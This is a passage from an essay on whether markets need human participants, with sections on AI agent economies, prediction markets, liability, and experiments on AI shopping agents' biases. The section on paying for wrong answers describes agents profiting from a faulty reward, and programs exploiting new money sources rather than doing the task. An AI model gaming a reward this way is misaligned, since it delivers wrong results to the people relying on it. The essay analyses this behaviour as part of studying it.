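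The economy's averages are better than the comparison in the other three tasks, so it does seem to add something, at least with the fairly weak models used for mathematics and the small societies of 10 to 17 agents tested so far (John 2026, *Building an Economy of AI Minds*). John reports that the researchers still plan to compare societies with single models that have the same computing budget, so some of the advantage might come from extra computation.

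The tests on company filings also show which parts of the economy matter most. Removing the auction lowered the average from 52.5 to 48.0. It fell to 33.5 when the researchers stopped copying successful agents, and to 26.0 when they stopped introducing amended versions of failed ones. Replacing agents that did badly therefore contributed much more than bidding did. Bankruptcy evidently changes which programs remain, though whether it gives a program a stake in the sense that a person has one is a separate question.

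### Paying for wrong answers

The same economy would work as smoothly with a bad reward. Suppose whoever marks the mathematics problems makes a mistake in the answer key, so the task pays 10 for a particular wrong answer and nothing for the right one. A still bids 2 and B still bids 5. B answers correctly, so it receives nothing and loses its bid of 5 each time it acts.

Now a newcomer, C, bids 6 and habitually makes the same error that is in the key. C pays A 6 and collects 10, for a gain of 4. A also gains 4, for writing plans that lead to the error. B no longer wins any auctions, and rent uses up its remaining money. The system then makes altered copies of C, some of which may make the error even more reliably.

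The mechanism still works, and only the reward is wrong, like the dial in the earlier thermostat example. The reward defines what counts as an error, losses signal it, and agents that don't respond go bankrupt. The proof about bids also holds, because *V* depends on what the task pays and not on whether the answer is true.

Baum and Durdanovic required that every payment by one program be income for another, so that new money could come only from solving problems. When they relaxed this requirement in various ways, the programs learned to exploit each new source of money instead of moving the blocks correctly.

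Qi and colleagues prove that malicious agents die out, but they define malicious agents as those that bid more than they can expect to earn. C makes a profit, so it is not malicious in this sense. They also acknowledge that a cartel can survive and may even become a monopoly. Payments among its members cancel out, so it stays in business as long as the group as a whole doesn't lose money. The economy removes unprofitable agents, so it removes harmful ones only if the rewards make harm unprofitable.

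Many real customers would notice the wrong answers and stop paying, which is how a market with people in it would correct the problem. These customers are outside the society of agents, and their reason for wanting the right answer doesn't depend on the answer key. If another program did the paying and used the same key, nothing in the chain would flag the wrong answers.

### Congestion and prices

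The strong claim has better support from experiments in which AI agents had to coordinate without prices. In *The Tragedy of the Agentic Commons* (2026), the essayist Rohit Krishnan and the economist Alex Imas simulated a marketplace where customers look for contractors. They found that AI helped at first, because a language model could infer more about a customer's tastes from a few paragraphs of text than a standard form could capture.

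When every customer had an agent, contractors received five times as many requests, the share that got a response fell from 48 per cent to 2 per cent, and net welfare dropped by 88 per cent. Each agent acted reasonably for its own customer, but together they made the contractors' inboxes useless. When Krishnan and Imas introduced money and prices, which let agents signal how strongly a customer wanted a match, the marketplace recovered most of the loss.

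The agents did not devise this remedy themselves. In a companion experiment, Imas and Krishnan gave each agent one good, assigned it another to obtain, and let the agents barter. Even with only 8 to 12 agents, fewer than half of the attempts succeeded. A central planner helped only slightly. The agents could also issue IOUs, but these never became money, even though the models could identify money as a sensible solution in conversation. Once the experimenters set up an exchange, every agent obtained the good it was assigned to seek.

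This is weaker support for Hayek than it first appears. In the run with eight agents, prices on the exchange stayed fixed, so they can't have shown what had become scarce. The exchange helped because an agent could sell to anyone and buy from anyone, instead of having to find a partner who wanted exactly what it had. Human societies took a very long time to develop money, so a failure to invent it within a short experiment doesn't show that AI agents never would.

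Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, tested how AI agents share a resource without prices. The resource could stand for electricity or bandwidth. In each round, three or four agents decided whether to use it, and lost a point if they used it while it was overloaded. They could see how many had used it in recent rounds. Agents based on larger models overloaded the resource 72.5 per cent of the time, and those based on smaller models 53.8 per cent, although other differences between the runs may explain part of that gap. If the agents had decided by flipping suitably weighted coins, they would have overloaded it about 26 per cent of the time with three agents and room for one, or 31 per cent with four agents and room for two.

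Here the agents had both a signal and a penalty, yet they did worse than chance. Mori and Johnson's explanation is that agents that reason alike about the same history tend to reach the same conclusion at the same time. If they all see that the resource was free last time, they all go for it. Human traders differ in habits and knowledge, and some of that variety may be useful to a market even when it looks like error. An economy could lose that variety if millions of people use the same few models.

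People also fail at such tasks. Mori and Johnson cite experiments in which human players of the same game swung between overcrowding places and leaving them empty. Gjerstad and Shachat recall that when Edward Chamberlin had people haggle in pairs in the 1940s, prices were volatile and the traders captured only a fraction of the possible gains. Vernon Smith got much better results in 1962 by having people trade in a double auction. So the failures of AI agents are mostly evidence that markets need suitable rules, whether the traders are people or AI agents.

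### Who set the standard?

The strong claim, that markets need human participants to correct themselves, is false as a general rule. Programs can allocate goods efficiently, weed out bad performers and improve through competition without a person taking part in any trade. But these successes all come from settings where someone could score the result, and they provide much less evidence about goods whose quality is hard to judge or whose buyers are unsure what they want.

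In every case, people outside the market also decided what counted as success. Gode and Sunder assigned the values and costs, while Baum and Durdanovic decided that copying a stack of blocks would earn a reward. Krishnan and Imas gave each simulated customer six numbers as "true preferences" and scored each match against them, so they had defined the measure behind the 88 per cent loss of welfare.

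In Economy of Minds, the agents depend on this outside source for any net gain. Payments between agents cancel out, so in the worked example the society gains the 10 that the task pays minus the 2 that goes to the house, which leaves 3 for A and 5 for B, or 8 in total. If the task paid nothing, the agents together would lose 2 each time, plus rent. Some might live for a while on the starting money that newcomers bring, but trade among the agents could not create wealth by itself.

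An economy of machines outside the laboratory might not need a person to supply the reward. Pueyo imagines firms that buy from one another to grow, and their reward would come from the energy and materials they acquired. They would compete on growth, a standard that no one would have had to choose.

Su and her colleagues would like agents eventually to revise the rules of their own economy, which John notes are still designed by humans. Agents could compare two sets of rules by seeing which earned them more reward, and this might well produce better rules than a human designer would think of. But with the faulty answer key, agents would earn more reward under the rules that produced wrong answers faster. Someone would have to check the key against the mathematics to find the fault.

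## Must those who choose bear the consequences?

Checking an answer key is dull work, so people need a reason to do it. A customer who has paid for the answers has one, because mistakes will cost them money. This example might suggest, though it doesn't prove, that people choose well only when they bear the consequences of choosing badly. If that were true, AI agents would be poor replacements for people, because the agents have nothing of their own to lose.

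This conclusion conflates three effects of consequences, which motivate people to choose carefully, inform them about their choices, and remove those who keep choosing badly. A restaurant owner who buys fish every morning inspects it closely because she pays for whatever ends up in the bin. When diners send back the mackerel, she learns something about her supplier that she could not see at the market. If she keeps buying bad fish, the restaurant closes and she stops buying fish for diners. A chef on a fixed salary who did the buying would learn just as much from the returned plates but would have less reason to be careful.

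### Playing at markets

Mises thought only owners could choose properly. In 1920 he argued that a state that owned every machine and field could not run an economy rationally. Nobody would buy or sell these things, so they would have no prices, and a manager could not tell whether a railway or a canal was the cheaper way to move coal. Some socialists answered that state managers could trade with one another as if they were owners. Mises replied in *Human Action* that they wanted people "to play market as children play war, railroad, or school". A manager bidding for the state's capital would not be risking his own wealth, as an investor does, so the capital would tend to go to the most optimistic bidder.

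The Polish economist Oskar Lange gave the best-known answer in *On the Economic Theory of Socialism* (1936–37). In his scheme consumers spend their wages as they like, and a planning board and its managers do the rest:

1. The board announces a price for every material and machine.
2. Each manager picks the mix of inputs that makes the product most cheaply at those prices.
3. The manager expands output until one more unit would cost as much to make as it sells for.
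4. The board raises the price of anything that runs short and lowers the price of anything that piles up, and the managers recalculate.

Managers can do this without owning property, as long as they have the rules and honest figures. In an essay published in 1967, Lange added that a computer could now solve the equations in less than a second.

Gode and Sunder's random trading programs count in Lange's favour, since they owned nothing and still got the goods to the buyers who valued them most. But the experimenters had given each seller its cost. Hayek objected to Lange in 1940 that nobody knows the lowest possible cost of making something until someone who believes in a cheaper method tries it at his own risk. An inspector who sees high costs can't easily tell whether the manager was wasteful or unlucky. Lange left it to sociologists to decide whether officials would manage as well as entrepreneurs,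 a question that covered most of what worried Mises.

### Firms that could not fail

In 1968 Hungary abolished compulsory production targets and told state firms to earn profits. The Hungarian economist János Kornai observed these firms and, in *Economics of Shortage* (1980), described their budget constraints as soft. A firm has a soft budget constraint if it can spend more than it earns and expect someone else, usually the state, to cover the difference through subsidies, tax relief, loans that nobody expects it to repay, or permission to raise prices. Under a hard budget constraint, a firm that spends more than it earns must eventually close.

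Kornai and his colleague Ágnes Matits compared firms' profits before and after the state's taxes and subsidies. The state took so much from profitable firms and gave so much to unprofitable ones that a firm's profit before these transfers was a poor guide to its profit afterwards. Managers sensibly gave little attention to the price of materials, spent their time lobbying ministries, and asked for as much investment as they could get, because they lost little if a project failed. Kornai thought this limitless demand helped to cause the chronic shortages of socialist economies. The economist Stanisław Gomulka disagreed, and blamed the shortages mainly on prices that could not rise.

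These firms' accounts still recorded their losses, but the losses didn't give decision-makers a reason to care or remove those who failed. Kornai's idea also corrects Mises, because private ownership doesn't prevent this problem if owners expect a rescue, as with the American banks of 2008, which had private shareholders.

### Voting at almost no cost

If people choose well only when they bear the consequences of their own mistakes, we should expect voters to choose terribly. Andrew Gelman, Nate Silver and Aaron Edlin estimated in *What Is the Probability Your Vote Will Make a Difference?* (2012) that an average American's vote had about a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election. If electing the better candidate would have made a voter $10,000 richer, voting for that candidate was worth about a sixtieth of a cent to her.

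Geoffrey Brennan and Loren Lomasky argued in *Democracy and Decision* (1993) that people vote largely to express something, much as fans cheer for a team, because a single vote hardly affects the result. A shopper who takes the red coat gives up the blue one, but a voter who picks one party gives up almost nothing. Someone who likes to think of herself as generous can vote for a tax that would cost her £1,000, because her vote raises the amount she can expect to pay by only a tiny fraction of a penny. She might well reject the same tax if the decision were hers alone.

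Bryan Caplan, in *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007), applied the same reasoning to beliefs. People enjoy some beliefs, such as that foreigners are to blame for their troubles, and drop them only when they lose too much by holding them. An importer who misjudges foreigners loses money, but a voter who misjudges them loses nothing and can keep the belief. Caplan calls this rational irrationality. His main evidence is a 1996 survey in which the American public and professional economists disagreed about trade, jobs and prices, even after he adjusted for differences such as income and education. The survey can't show that the public disagrees with economists because voters lose nothing by being wrong, and the argument also depends on the economists being right.

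Elections might still correct errors. The oldest reason comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, who showed in 1785 that a majority can be far more reliable than its members. If 10,001 people vote independently and each has a 51 per cent chance of being right, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time. If each has a 49 per cent chance, the majority is right about 2 per cent of the time. Caplan claims, in effect, that voters' chance of being right is below 50 per cent on some economic questions.

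A low personal stake can also make voters less selfish. Edlin, Gelman and Noah Kaplan pointed out in *Voting as a Rational Choice* (2007) that a vote affects everyone. If the better candidate would make each of 300 million people $100 better off, a vote with a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the election is worth $500 to the country. Almost none of that $500 would go to the voter, but if she cares even slightly about strangers, she has a reason to vote thoughtfully.

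An election can remove a minister however casually people vote, and it leaves the voters in place. Voters have little motive to study a proposal in advance, but they learn something about a policy without effort by living under it, which is why many judge a government by its results. Elections are therefore better at removing a government whose failure everyone can feel than at stopping a policy whose harm is slow or hard to trace.

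### Real money and play money

Prediction markets let researchers measure how much it matters that choosers risk their own money, because some use real money and others use points. Traders buy contracts that pay, say, 100 if a team wins and nothing if it loses, so a price of 65 implies a 65 per cent chance.

Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues (2004), in *Prediction Markets*, compared two such exchanges over 208 American football games. Customers of TradeSports, an Irish betting site, put an average of $7,530 into each contract. NewsFutures, which Servan-Schreiber ran, was a free game where the players with the most play money could bid for a few prizes. For each game, they recorded the last price before noon on game day. The average error, measured as the probability the price implied for the losing team, was 0.439 with real money and 0.436 with play money.

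They also entered both markets in a contest against 1,947 people. The contest awarded 100 − 400*q*² points per game, where *q* is the probability that a contestant gave to the loser. Under this formula, contestants can expect the most points when they enter the probability they actually believe. Someone who believes a team has a 70 per cent chance of winning can expect 16 points by entering 70 and none by entering 90. NewsFutures was 11th and TradeSports 12th after fourteen weeks, and they finished the season 6th and 8th.

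Football may be the easiest subject for play-money markets to predict as well as real-money ones. According to *Prediction Without Markets*, the Las Vegas betting market predicts final scores only 3 per cent more accurately than a simple statistical model, and 1 per cent more accurately than a poll of enthusiasts. Newspapers and bookmakers have already found most of what can be known, so a trader who works harder has little to add.

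Results on other subjects are mixed. Research from 2005 found that real money made no difference to accuracy for team sports, but that real-money markets did significantly better on the daily direction of the Dow Jones share index and on a small set of other events. To check this, *Incentive and Accuracy Issues in Movie Prediction Markets*, by Gruca, Berg and Cipriano, compared forecasts of the takings of 19 films. The average error was 31 per cent on the play-money Hollywood Stock Exchange and 41 per cent on the real-money Iowa Electronic Market, a difference that could be due to chance. This is a weak test of personal stakes, though, because in nearly half of the Iowa markets all the traders were students using $5 or $10 that the organisers had given them.

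*Real-Money Vs. Play-Money Forecasting Accuracy In Online Prediction Markets* (Deimer and Poblete, 2010) found that real-money markets were significantly more accurate than play-money markets once it compared contracts on the same events. But Hypermind (2026), a company that runs a play-money market and has a commercial interest in the result, reports that its market is about as accurate as the large real-money exchanges Polymarket and Kalshi. Real money probably helps when forecasters can find information that isn't already in the newspapers. Still, people who can lose only points forecast well, so pride and small prizes seem to make them quite careful.

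### How markets stop listening to bad traders

Prediction markets also show that removal can be gradual. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) cites a result by Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz for traders to whom doubling £10 matters as much as doubling £1,000. The price then equals the traders' average belief, weighted by their budgets:

*p* = (*w*₁*b*₁ + *w*₂*b*₂ + …) / (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + …)

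Here *w* is a trader's budget and *b* the probability the trader gives to the event. Suppose Ann has £900 and thinks an event has a 60 per cent chance, while Bob has £100 and thinks it has a 90 per cent chance. The price is 63. Under the same assumption, a trader ends up with *w* × *b*/*p* if the event happens, in which case Ann now has £857 and Bob £143. If they disagree in the same way next time, the price will be about 64, because Bob's opinion now counts for more, even though nobody has left the market.

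The arithmetic is the same with play money. NewsFutures gave more play money to anyone who ran low, so losing traders were never forced out, yet its best traders built up as much as 20,000 times the starting allowance. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues suggest that play money may even weight opinions better than real money does, since nobody can inherit it.

Play-money markets may not become more accurate with age, even if bad traders gradually lose influence, because worse ones can keep arriving. Gruca and colleagues looked for improvement in the Hollywood Stock Exchange's forecasts of more than 500 opening weekends and found none. The average error was 37 per cent in 1999, 30 per cent in 2000 and 36 per cent in 2002. They attribute this to newcomers, who made fresh mistakes as membership grew from 350,000 in 1999 to over a million by 2003.

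### Forecasters with nothing to lose

AI forecasters are a purer test than play-money traders, who still have their pride at stake. In September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest on the forecasting site Metaculus, for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). The 20 August leaderboard, reproduced in de Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), had a bot called laertes first with 661 points, the best human second with 621, and two more bots fourth and fifth.

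*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a stricter comparison, in which a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap far too small to distinguish from luck (*p* = 0.935). The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Individually, four of the ten professionals still outscored every bot.

Metaculus (2026) lets bots enter the Cup, but only people can win money there. In its separate tournaments for bots, it offers developers $50,000 a season, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI donate credits to cover the cost of running the models. Every bot's developer therefore has something to gain, but loses little more than time if the bot does badly. The bot itself doesn't need a prize to read the news carefully, because how much it reads depends on its instructions and computing budget.

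Removal matters as much for bots as for people, and perhaps more. When Wilson put all 274 bots into one team, it lost to the professionals by 12.08 points per question, while a team of the top ten lost by 0.26. Ignoring the bots with worse records made almost all the difference between a mediocre forecaster and an excellent one. In the spring season, Metaculus picked the top ten using only questions that the professionals had not answered, so a bot could not get into the team through luck on the questions used to compare the team with the professionals.

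A score can therefore replace a personal stake, at least in forecasting. But forecasting is unusually easy to score, because every question in these tournaments has an answer within months, and Metaculus looks it up and publishes it. A family choosing between two sofas has no published answer to check its choice against.

### Who pays for an agent's mistakes

Suppose a household gives its shopping agent £100 a week, and the agent spends £20 of it on ten kilos of rice that nobody wants. The household is £20 worse off, while the agent has £20 less to spend only until Monday, when the household tops up the account, as a ministry might have done for a Hungarian steelworks. Unlike the steelworks, the agent doesn't lobby for its subsidy, but the budget alone gives it no reason to shop better next week.

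The care has to come from elsewhere, mostly from the developer, who can score the agent's purchases during training and correct it. It is harder to make sure the agent learns how its purchases turned out. The household finds out about the rice by opening the cupboard, but the agent finds out only if someone tells it. People who eat at a bad restaurant know the food was bad even if they don't complain, and they don't go back. If they send an agent for the food and don't tell it the food was bad, it may keep going to the same restaurant every week.

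A household can cancel an agent more easily than it could sack a cook. Economy of Minds similarly removes agents that go bankrupt, but because their bids are fixed, the prospect of bankruptcy gives them no reason to take more care. Removing one agent also may not remove the fault. If a million households use the same model and one cancels, 999,999 copies are still buying rice. The developer could withdraw the model, but that would remove all the copies, including those that were doing fine.

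The law mostly leaves the loss with whoever uses the software agent. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) treats a computer program as a tool of the person using it, so the program itself can't owe anyone anything. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which nearly every American state has adopted, two programs can make a binding contract even if no person looked at it, so a household whose program orders rice from a shop's program owes the shop for it. The Act lets people escape some mistakes, but only those they make themselves when dealing with someone else's program, such as typing 100 instead of 10.

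Courts have had to decide what counts as a mistake by a program. In 2017 a fault at the Singapore cryptocurrency exchange Quoine led a trading firm's program to sell ether at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades, and the firm sued. In 2020 Singapore's highest court held that Quoine had no right to reverse them. The judges looked at what the programmer had known when writing the software, because software has no knowledge of its own. Quoine's own oversights had triggered the fault, so the loss in this case fell on a party that could have prevented it.

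Companies also answer for what their programs tell customers. An Air Canada chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could claim a bereavement discount after flying, but the airline's policy didn't allow this. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages. The ruling put the cost on the business that chose the chatbot and can correct or replace it.

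The household with the rice is in a worse position. It knows about the mistake and pays for it, but can't repair the software. The developer can, but hasn't paid and may never hear about the rice. The European Union's new product liability rules, which cover products sold from 9 December 2026, let people sue software makers for injury, damaged property or destroyed data, but not for a mistaken purchase. A developer could voluntarily promise to refund purchases that the household did not want. It would then lose money on every claim and learn what had gone wrong, although households would have to bother to claim, and some would send back rice they had changed their minds about.

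## What happens to demand when AI agents do the shopping?

Ten kilos of unwanted rice is easy to notice. If the agent had instead bought the household's usual rice but paid 40p too much, nobody would have noticed or asked for a refund. An agent makes many small choices like this, and if millions of people delegate their shopping, those choices will help determine which products sell.

*Algorithmic Consumers* (2017), by the legal scholars Michal Gal and Niva Elkin-Koren, described software that decides what to buy and then buys it, several years before chatbots could make purchases. The person it acts for may take no part in the individual purchase. Gal and Elkin-Koren expected such software to save people effort and to resist some of the sales tricks that work on humans, but they worried that people would lose some autonomy.

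A delegated purchase has several steps:

1. A person asks for something, such as a television for under £500.
2. The agent asks about needs that the request leaves out, or guesses them.
3. It searches one or more shops.
4. It compares what it finds on price, features and reviews.
5. It picks a television, or decides that none is suitable.
6. It pays, and in some markets it haggles first.
7. The person keeps the television or sends it back.

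A shopper who uses AI only as an adviser takes over again at step 5, but one who delegates the purchase may not see any of the alternatives.

### How far delegation has gone

Most people who shop with AI still use it as an adviser. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that 54 per cent of American adults have used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23 per cent trust it to handle a transaction. The share who had used AI for shopping was 47 per cent in October 2025, according to *Visa signals AI checkout could soon go mainstream* (Digital Commerce 360, 2025).

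The figure for trust comes from a Harris Poll survey conducted for the card company Visa in May 2026. Visa also reports that trust rises to 61 per cent when Visa secures the payment, but it sells this service and so has an interest in that finding. The answer also varies with the question and the country. Elsewhere, Visa says a third of consumers are willing to let agents handle payments, citing research in the United States, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates for PYMNTS Intelligence's *2026 Global Digital Shopping Index* (2026).

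Actual use is much lower. AI assistants account for less than 1 per cent of retailers' web traffic, according to a Bain consultancy analysis that Wahba cites. That traffic is growing fast, and in November 2026 OpenAI introduced a wallet that lets agents pay within limits the customer sets. But agents still make so few real purchases that most of the evidence on how they choose comes from mock shops.

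### A mock shop with eight products

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock shop called ACES that displays two rows of four products. They used Amazon listings in eight categories, from toothpaste to washing machines. An agent looked at a screenshot of the page and put one product in the basket. They told it that the customer had no particular requirements and asked it to judge what would suit "a typical person".

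For each category the researchers generated 500 versions of the page. They shuffled the products, varied the prices, ratings and numbers of reviews, and attached tags at random. One tag marked a product as sponsored, another as the shop's "Overall Pick", and a third as low in stock. Because the positions and tags were random, differences in quality can't explain why a product sold better in one position than in another.

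They then fitted a conditional logit, a standard equation for choices among several options. It gives each product a score, *U*, and converts the scores into probabilities:

*P*(product *j*) = exp(*U*ⱼ) / [exp(*U*₁) + exp(*U*₂) + … + exp(*U*₈)]

A product's score is the sum of amounts for its position, its tags, the logarithm of its price, its rating, the logarithm of its number of reviews, and its own general appeal. Adding *β* to the score multiplies the product's odds of being chosen by exp(*β*). For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, the Overall Pick tag adds 1.06, which multiplies the odds by exp(1.06), or about 2.9. The tag would therefore raise a product's chance of being chosen from 10 per cent (odds of 1 to 9) to 24 per cent (odds of 2.9 to 9).

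All three agents in the main experiment preferred cheaper products with higher ratings and more reviews, as a sensible shopper would. They also preferred certain places on the page. If all eight products were identical, a shopper who didn't care about position would choose each place 12.5 per cent of the time. The fitted equation implies these percentages instead:

| Agent's model | Top row, 1st | Top row, 2nd | Top row, 3rd | Top row, 4th | Whole bottom row |
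|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | 27 | 23 | 15 | 23 |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 37 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 26 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 13 | 8 | 20 | 17 | 41 |

The best place for a shop to put a product depends on which AI model is doing the shopping. The top left corner is excellent for selling to GPT-4.1 but slightly worse than average for Claude Sonnet 4.

The same equation can express the value of a product's position in money. For Claude Sonnet 4, the top row adds 1.224 to a product's score, while a price increase subtracts 1.623 times the logarithm of the factor by which the price rises. The two effects cancel when that factor is exp(1.224/1.623), or about 2.1. By this estimate, the agent would be as likely to buy a £106 lamp in the top row as the same lamp for £50 directly below it. The researchers kept their price changes moderate, so a doubling is probably outside the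 range they tested. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the top row is worth only about 17 per cent of the price.

Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference. The bias also persisted when they received a plain list of data with no pictures, so web page layout can't be the whole cause.

In a separate test, one product was rated 0.1 stars higher than otherwise identical alternatives, and Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose it 29 per cent of the time. A maker who had improved a product enough to earn that higher rating would have won fewer sales than it deserved.

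People, too, favour the top of a page and trust a shop's endorsements. The agents' sensitivity to price was broadly similar to published estimates for human shoppers. ACES had no human comparison group, so it doesn't show whether people would have chosen better.

### A change of model moves demand

Demand for a product can change when shoppers switch AI models, even if their preferences stay the same. When choosing a fitness watch in ACES, Claude Sonnet 4 picked the Fitbit Inspire 45 per cent of the time, while GPT-4.1 picked it about 25 per cent.

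Suppose a million households each ask an agent for a good fitness watch and say nothing more. About 450,000 of them get the Fitbit if all the agents run on Claude Sonnet 4, and about 250,000 if they all run on GPT-4.1. If the households then switch from Claude Sonnet 4 to GPT-4.1 because it is better at answering their email, Fitbit loses about 200,000 sales, or 44 per cent, to rival makers.

Fitbit's managers see the same drop in sales as they would if people had stopped liking the watch. They may cut the price, redesign the strap or discontinue the watch. Markets are supposed to respond to falling sales this way, but here no one who wears a watch would have caused the fall.

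Demand can shift without households switching agents. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the agent's purchases shifted substantially between products, and the row it bought from most often changed from the bottom to the top.

This example depends on the households telling their agents so little. The newer models in ACES almost never ignored an explicit budget, colour or brand, and an instruction to prioritise price made them much more sensitive to it. So a model's own tendencies matter most where people leave a choice open. A salesperson might also have steered an undecided customer, but thousands of salespeople have different favourites and change them at different times.

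The agents never bought certain brands of stapler, including Amazon Basics. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) reviews early evidence that demand from agents may be more uniform than demand from people. That would be bad for people with minority tastes, whom Mises thought markets served well, because an agent buying for a typical person would hardly ever choose lyric poetry. But the ACES instructions told agents to buy for a typical person, so the results may exaggerate how uniform agents' choices would be if they knew their customers.

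### Writing for the agent

Sellers can respond to agents without changing what they sell. Allouah and colleagues gave a second AI agent one seller's listing and its competitors' sales figures, and asked it to rewrite the product description without inventing any features. They recorded 200 purchases before the rewrite and 200 after it.

Rewriting a product's listing raised its market share by an average of 2.7 percentage points when Claude Sonnet 4 was the buyer, 4.8 points with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 points with GPT-4.1. The effect varied widely. Three quarters of the rewrites had no significant effect, but one raised a mousepad's share by 21.8 points and another raised a phone cover's by 23.6. These sellers had only one attempt, and their rivals did not respond. If every seller rewrote its listings, the gains might cancel out, even though all the sellers had paid for the rewriting.

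A better description may help a buyer by mentioning something useful that the old one left out. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026) measured effects that are harder to defend. The researchers showed AI models pairs of closely matched headphones or coffee machines, added one sentence to one product's description, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. That price increase measures how much the sentence is worth to the seller.

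Six of the sentences or phrasings won at least 95 per cent of choices when prices were equal, so they looked equally powerful, but their worth ranged from 1.6 to 21.4 per cent of the price. On $100 headphones, the weakest would have let the seller charge $1.60 more before losing its advantage, and the strongest $21.40 more. A listing gained one of the larger advantages by saying that nine out of ten buyers keep the product, when its rival reported the same return rate by saying that one in ten returns it.

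A claim such as "chosen by over 10,000 customers" contains some information, and a careful human might pay a little more because of it. But a seller can write it for free, and the models in the test had no way to check it. A seller who can earn 20 per cent more by adding one sentence has less reason to spend money on improving the headphones.

### The first offer

In many markets the seller also has an agent. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulation for Microsoft in which customers' agents deal with agents for businesses such as Mexican restaurants and building contractors. A customer's agent might look for a restaurant that serves empanadas and has free parking. It searches a directory, messages several restaurants, receives proposals and pays for one. The customer's agent doesn't have the prices at the start, and the restaurants' agents don't have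 the customer's budget.

The best AI models came close to the maximum possible benefit for customers, but only when the search function worked ideally. Results got much worse as the market grew. Every model was also strongly biased towards the first proposal it received, which made replying quickly 10 to 30 times as advantageous as making a better offer.

A restaurant in such a market would gain more from buying a faster computer than from hiring a better cook. The marketplace operator could remove the advantage of speed by holding all proposals for a minute and delivering them together. The agent would then choose from a list, and ACES suggests that the order of the list would affect its choice.

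### Do newer agents choose better?

Newer models have since replaced those tested in the main ACES experiment, and the Magentic Marketplace results also date from 2025. However, *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* found the same biases when it varied prices, ratings and persuasive wording in a different shopping environment, and concluded that agents are "strongly biased choosers". In a later poster on ACES, Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues report the same general patterns and show purchases by newer models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, but don't give the figures needed to tell whether the biases had shrunk. Buecheler and colleagues published in October 2026 but ran their full set of tests only on GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

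Newer models don't necessarily have weaker position biases. *Query Timing Produces Opposite Positional Biases Between LLMs and Humans* tested a task other than shopping and found stronger biases in newer models than in their predecessors. Some other work can't count as confirmation of position bias. For example, *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) simulates agents that give position far more weight than price and quality, an assumption taken partly from ACES.

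Latent Space's *Frontier AEO tracker* (2026) put 161 buying questions to seven set-ups of AI models in September 2026. All the models had the same first choice in 28 of the 161 categories. When asked about coding tools, they tended to recommend their own developers' products. Anthropic's models mostly recommended Claude Code and OpenAI's mostly recommended Codex, though some of OpenAI's models recommended Claude. These were recommendations, not purchases, but a developer whose agent buys what it recommends would be helping to set the standard by which its own products succeed.

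Visa (2026) ran the broadest test of whether current agents buy the right thing, giving 22 models from 12 developers 15 shopping tasks, with three attempts at each. The customer in each task was another AI agent with a list of requirements (Roberts, 2026, *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops*). It mentioned some of them at the start and revealed others only in conversation. For instance, a customer buying a television might need it to work with a child's games console. To pass, an agent had to discover every requirement and then buy a suitable product, or buy nothing if none was suitable.

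The agents passed 57.2 per cent of the time. The two best, from Google and Meta, passed 82.2 per cent of their attempts, and the worst passed 28.9 per cent. Asking good questions seems to have mattered, since the five models that uncovered the most requirements passed 70.2 per cent of the time and the five that uncovered the fewest passed 44.4 per cent. Models often failed to repeat a success, and passed all three attempts at a task only 34.2 per cent of the time.

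The agent bought something anyway in 54 per cent of the failed attempts, or about 23 per cent of all attempts. Some of these purchases may have been suitable, because an attempt also counted as a failure if the agent bought the right television without discovering every requirement. The pass rate is therefore a stricter measure than the share of customers who would have been happy. On the other hand, the simulated customers had a definite list of requirements, while real people may not know what they want until they see it.

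### Wider search and less effort

A person choosing a television usually gives up after a few pages of results. Some retailers block AI agents, but an agent can read every listing at the rest. It can also ask dozens of restaurants about parking, which few people would do by telephone. This kind of search could help a market correct itself better. A small firm with an excellent product on the fortieth page of results has a better chance of a sale if an agent reads that far, and an established firm can rely less on customers not bothering to look elsewhere.

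Agents might also strengthen consumer sovereignty for people with unusual wants, provided they tell their agents what they want. Someone who needs a left-handed tin opener could find one without spending an evening searching. This has limits. In Krishnan and Imas's simulation, everyone's agents contacted the same contractors and overwhelmed them.

Agents may be less easily swayed by some advertising too. In ACES, a "Sponsored" tag reduced a product's chance of selection from 10 per cent to between 8 and 9 per cent. But sponsorship usually also buys a better position, and for two of the three models, being in the top row raised a product's chance of selection by far more than the tag lowered it.

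*Project Deal* (2026), a small market run by Anthropic, shows how much effort agents can save. In interviews of under ten minutes, 69 Anthropic employees told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell. Each had $100 to spend. For a week, their agents advertised the goods, haggled and closed deals on the office messaging system without consulting anyone. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees then met to exchange the goods.

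Most participants said they would do it again, and 46 per cent said they would pay for such a service. But they were colleagues who had volunteered, and no professional sellers were trying to exploit them, so strangers might be less pleased. Still, they would probably have kept much of what they sold if agents had not done the selling.

### Losses that nobody notices

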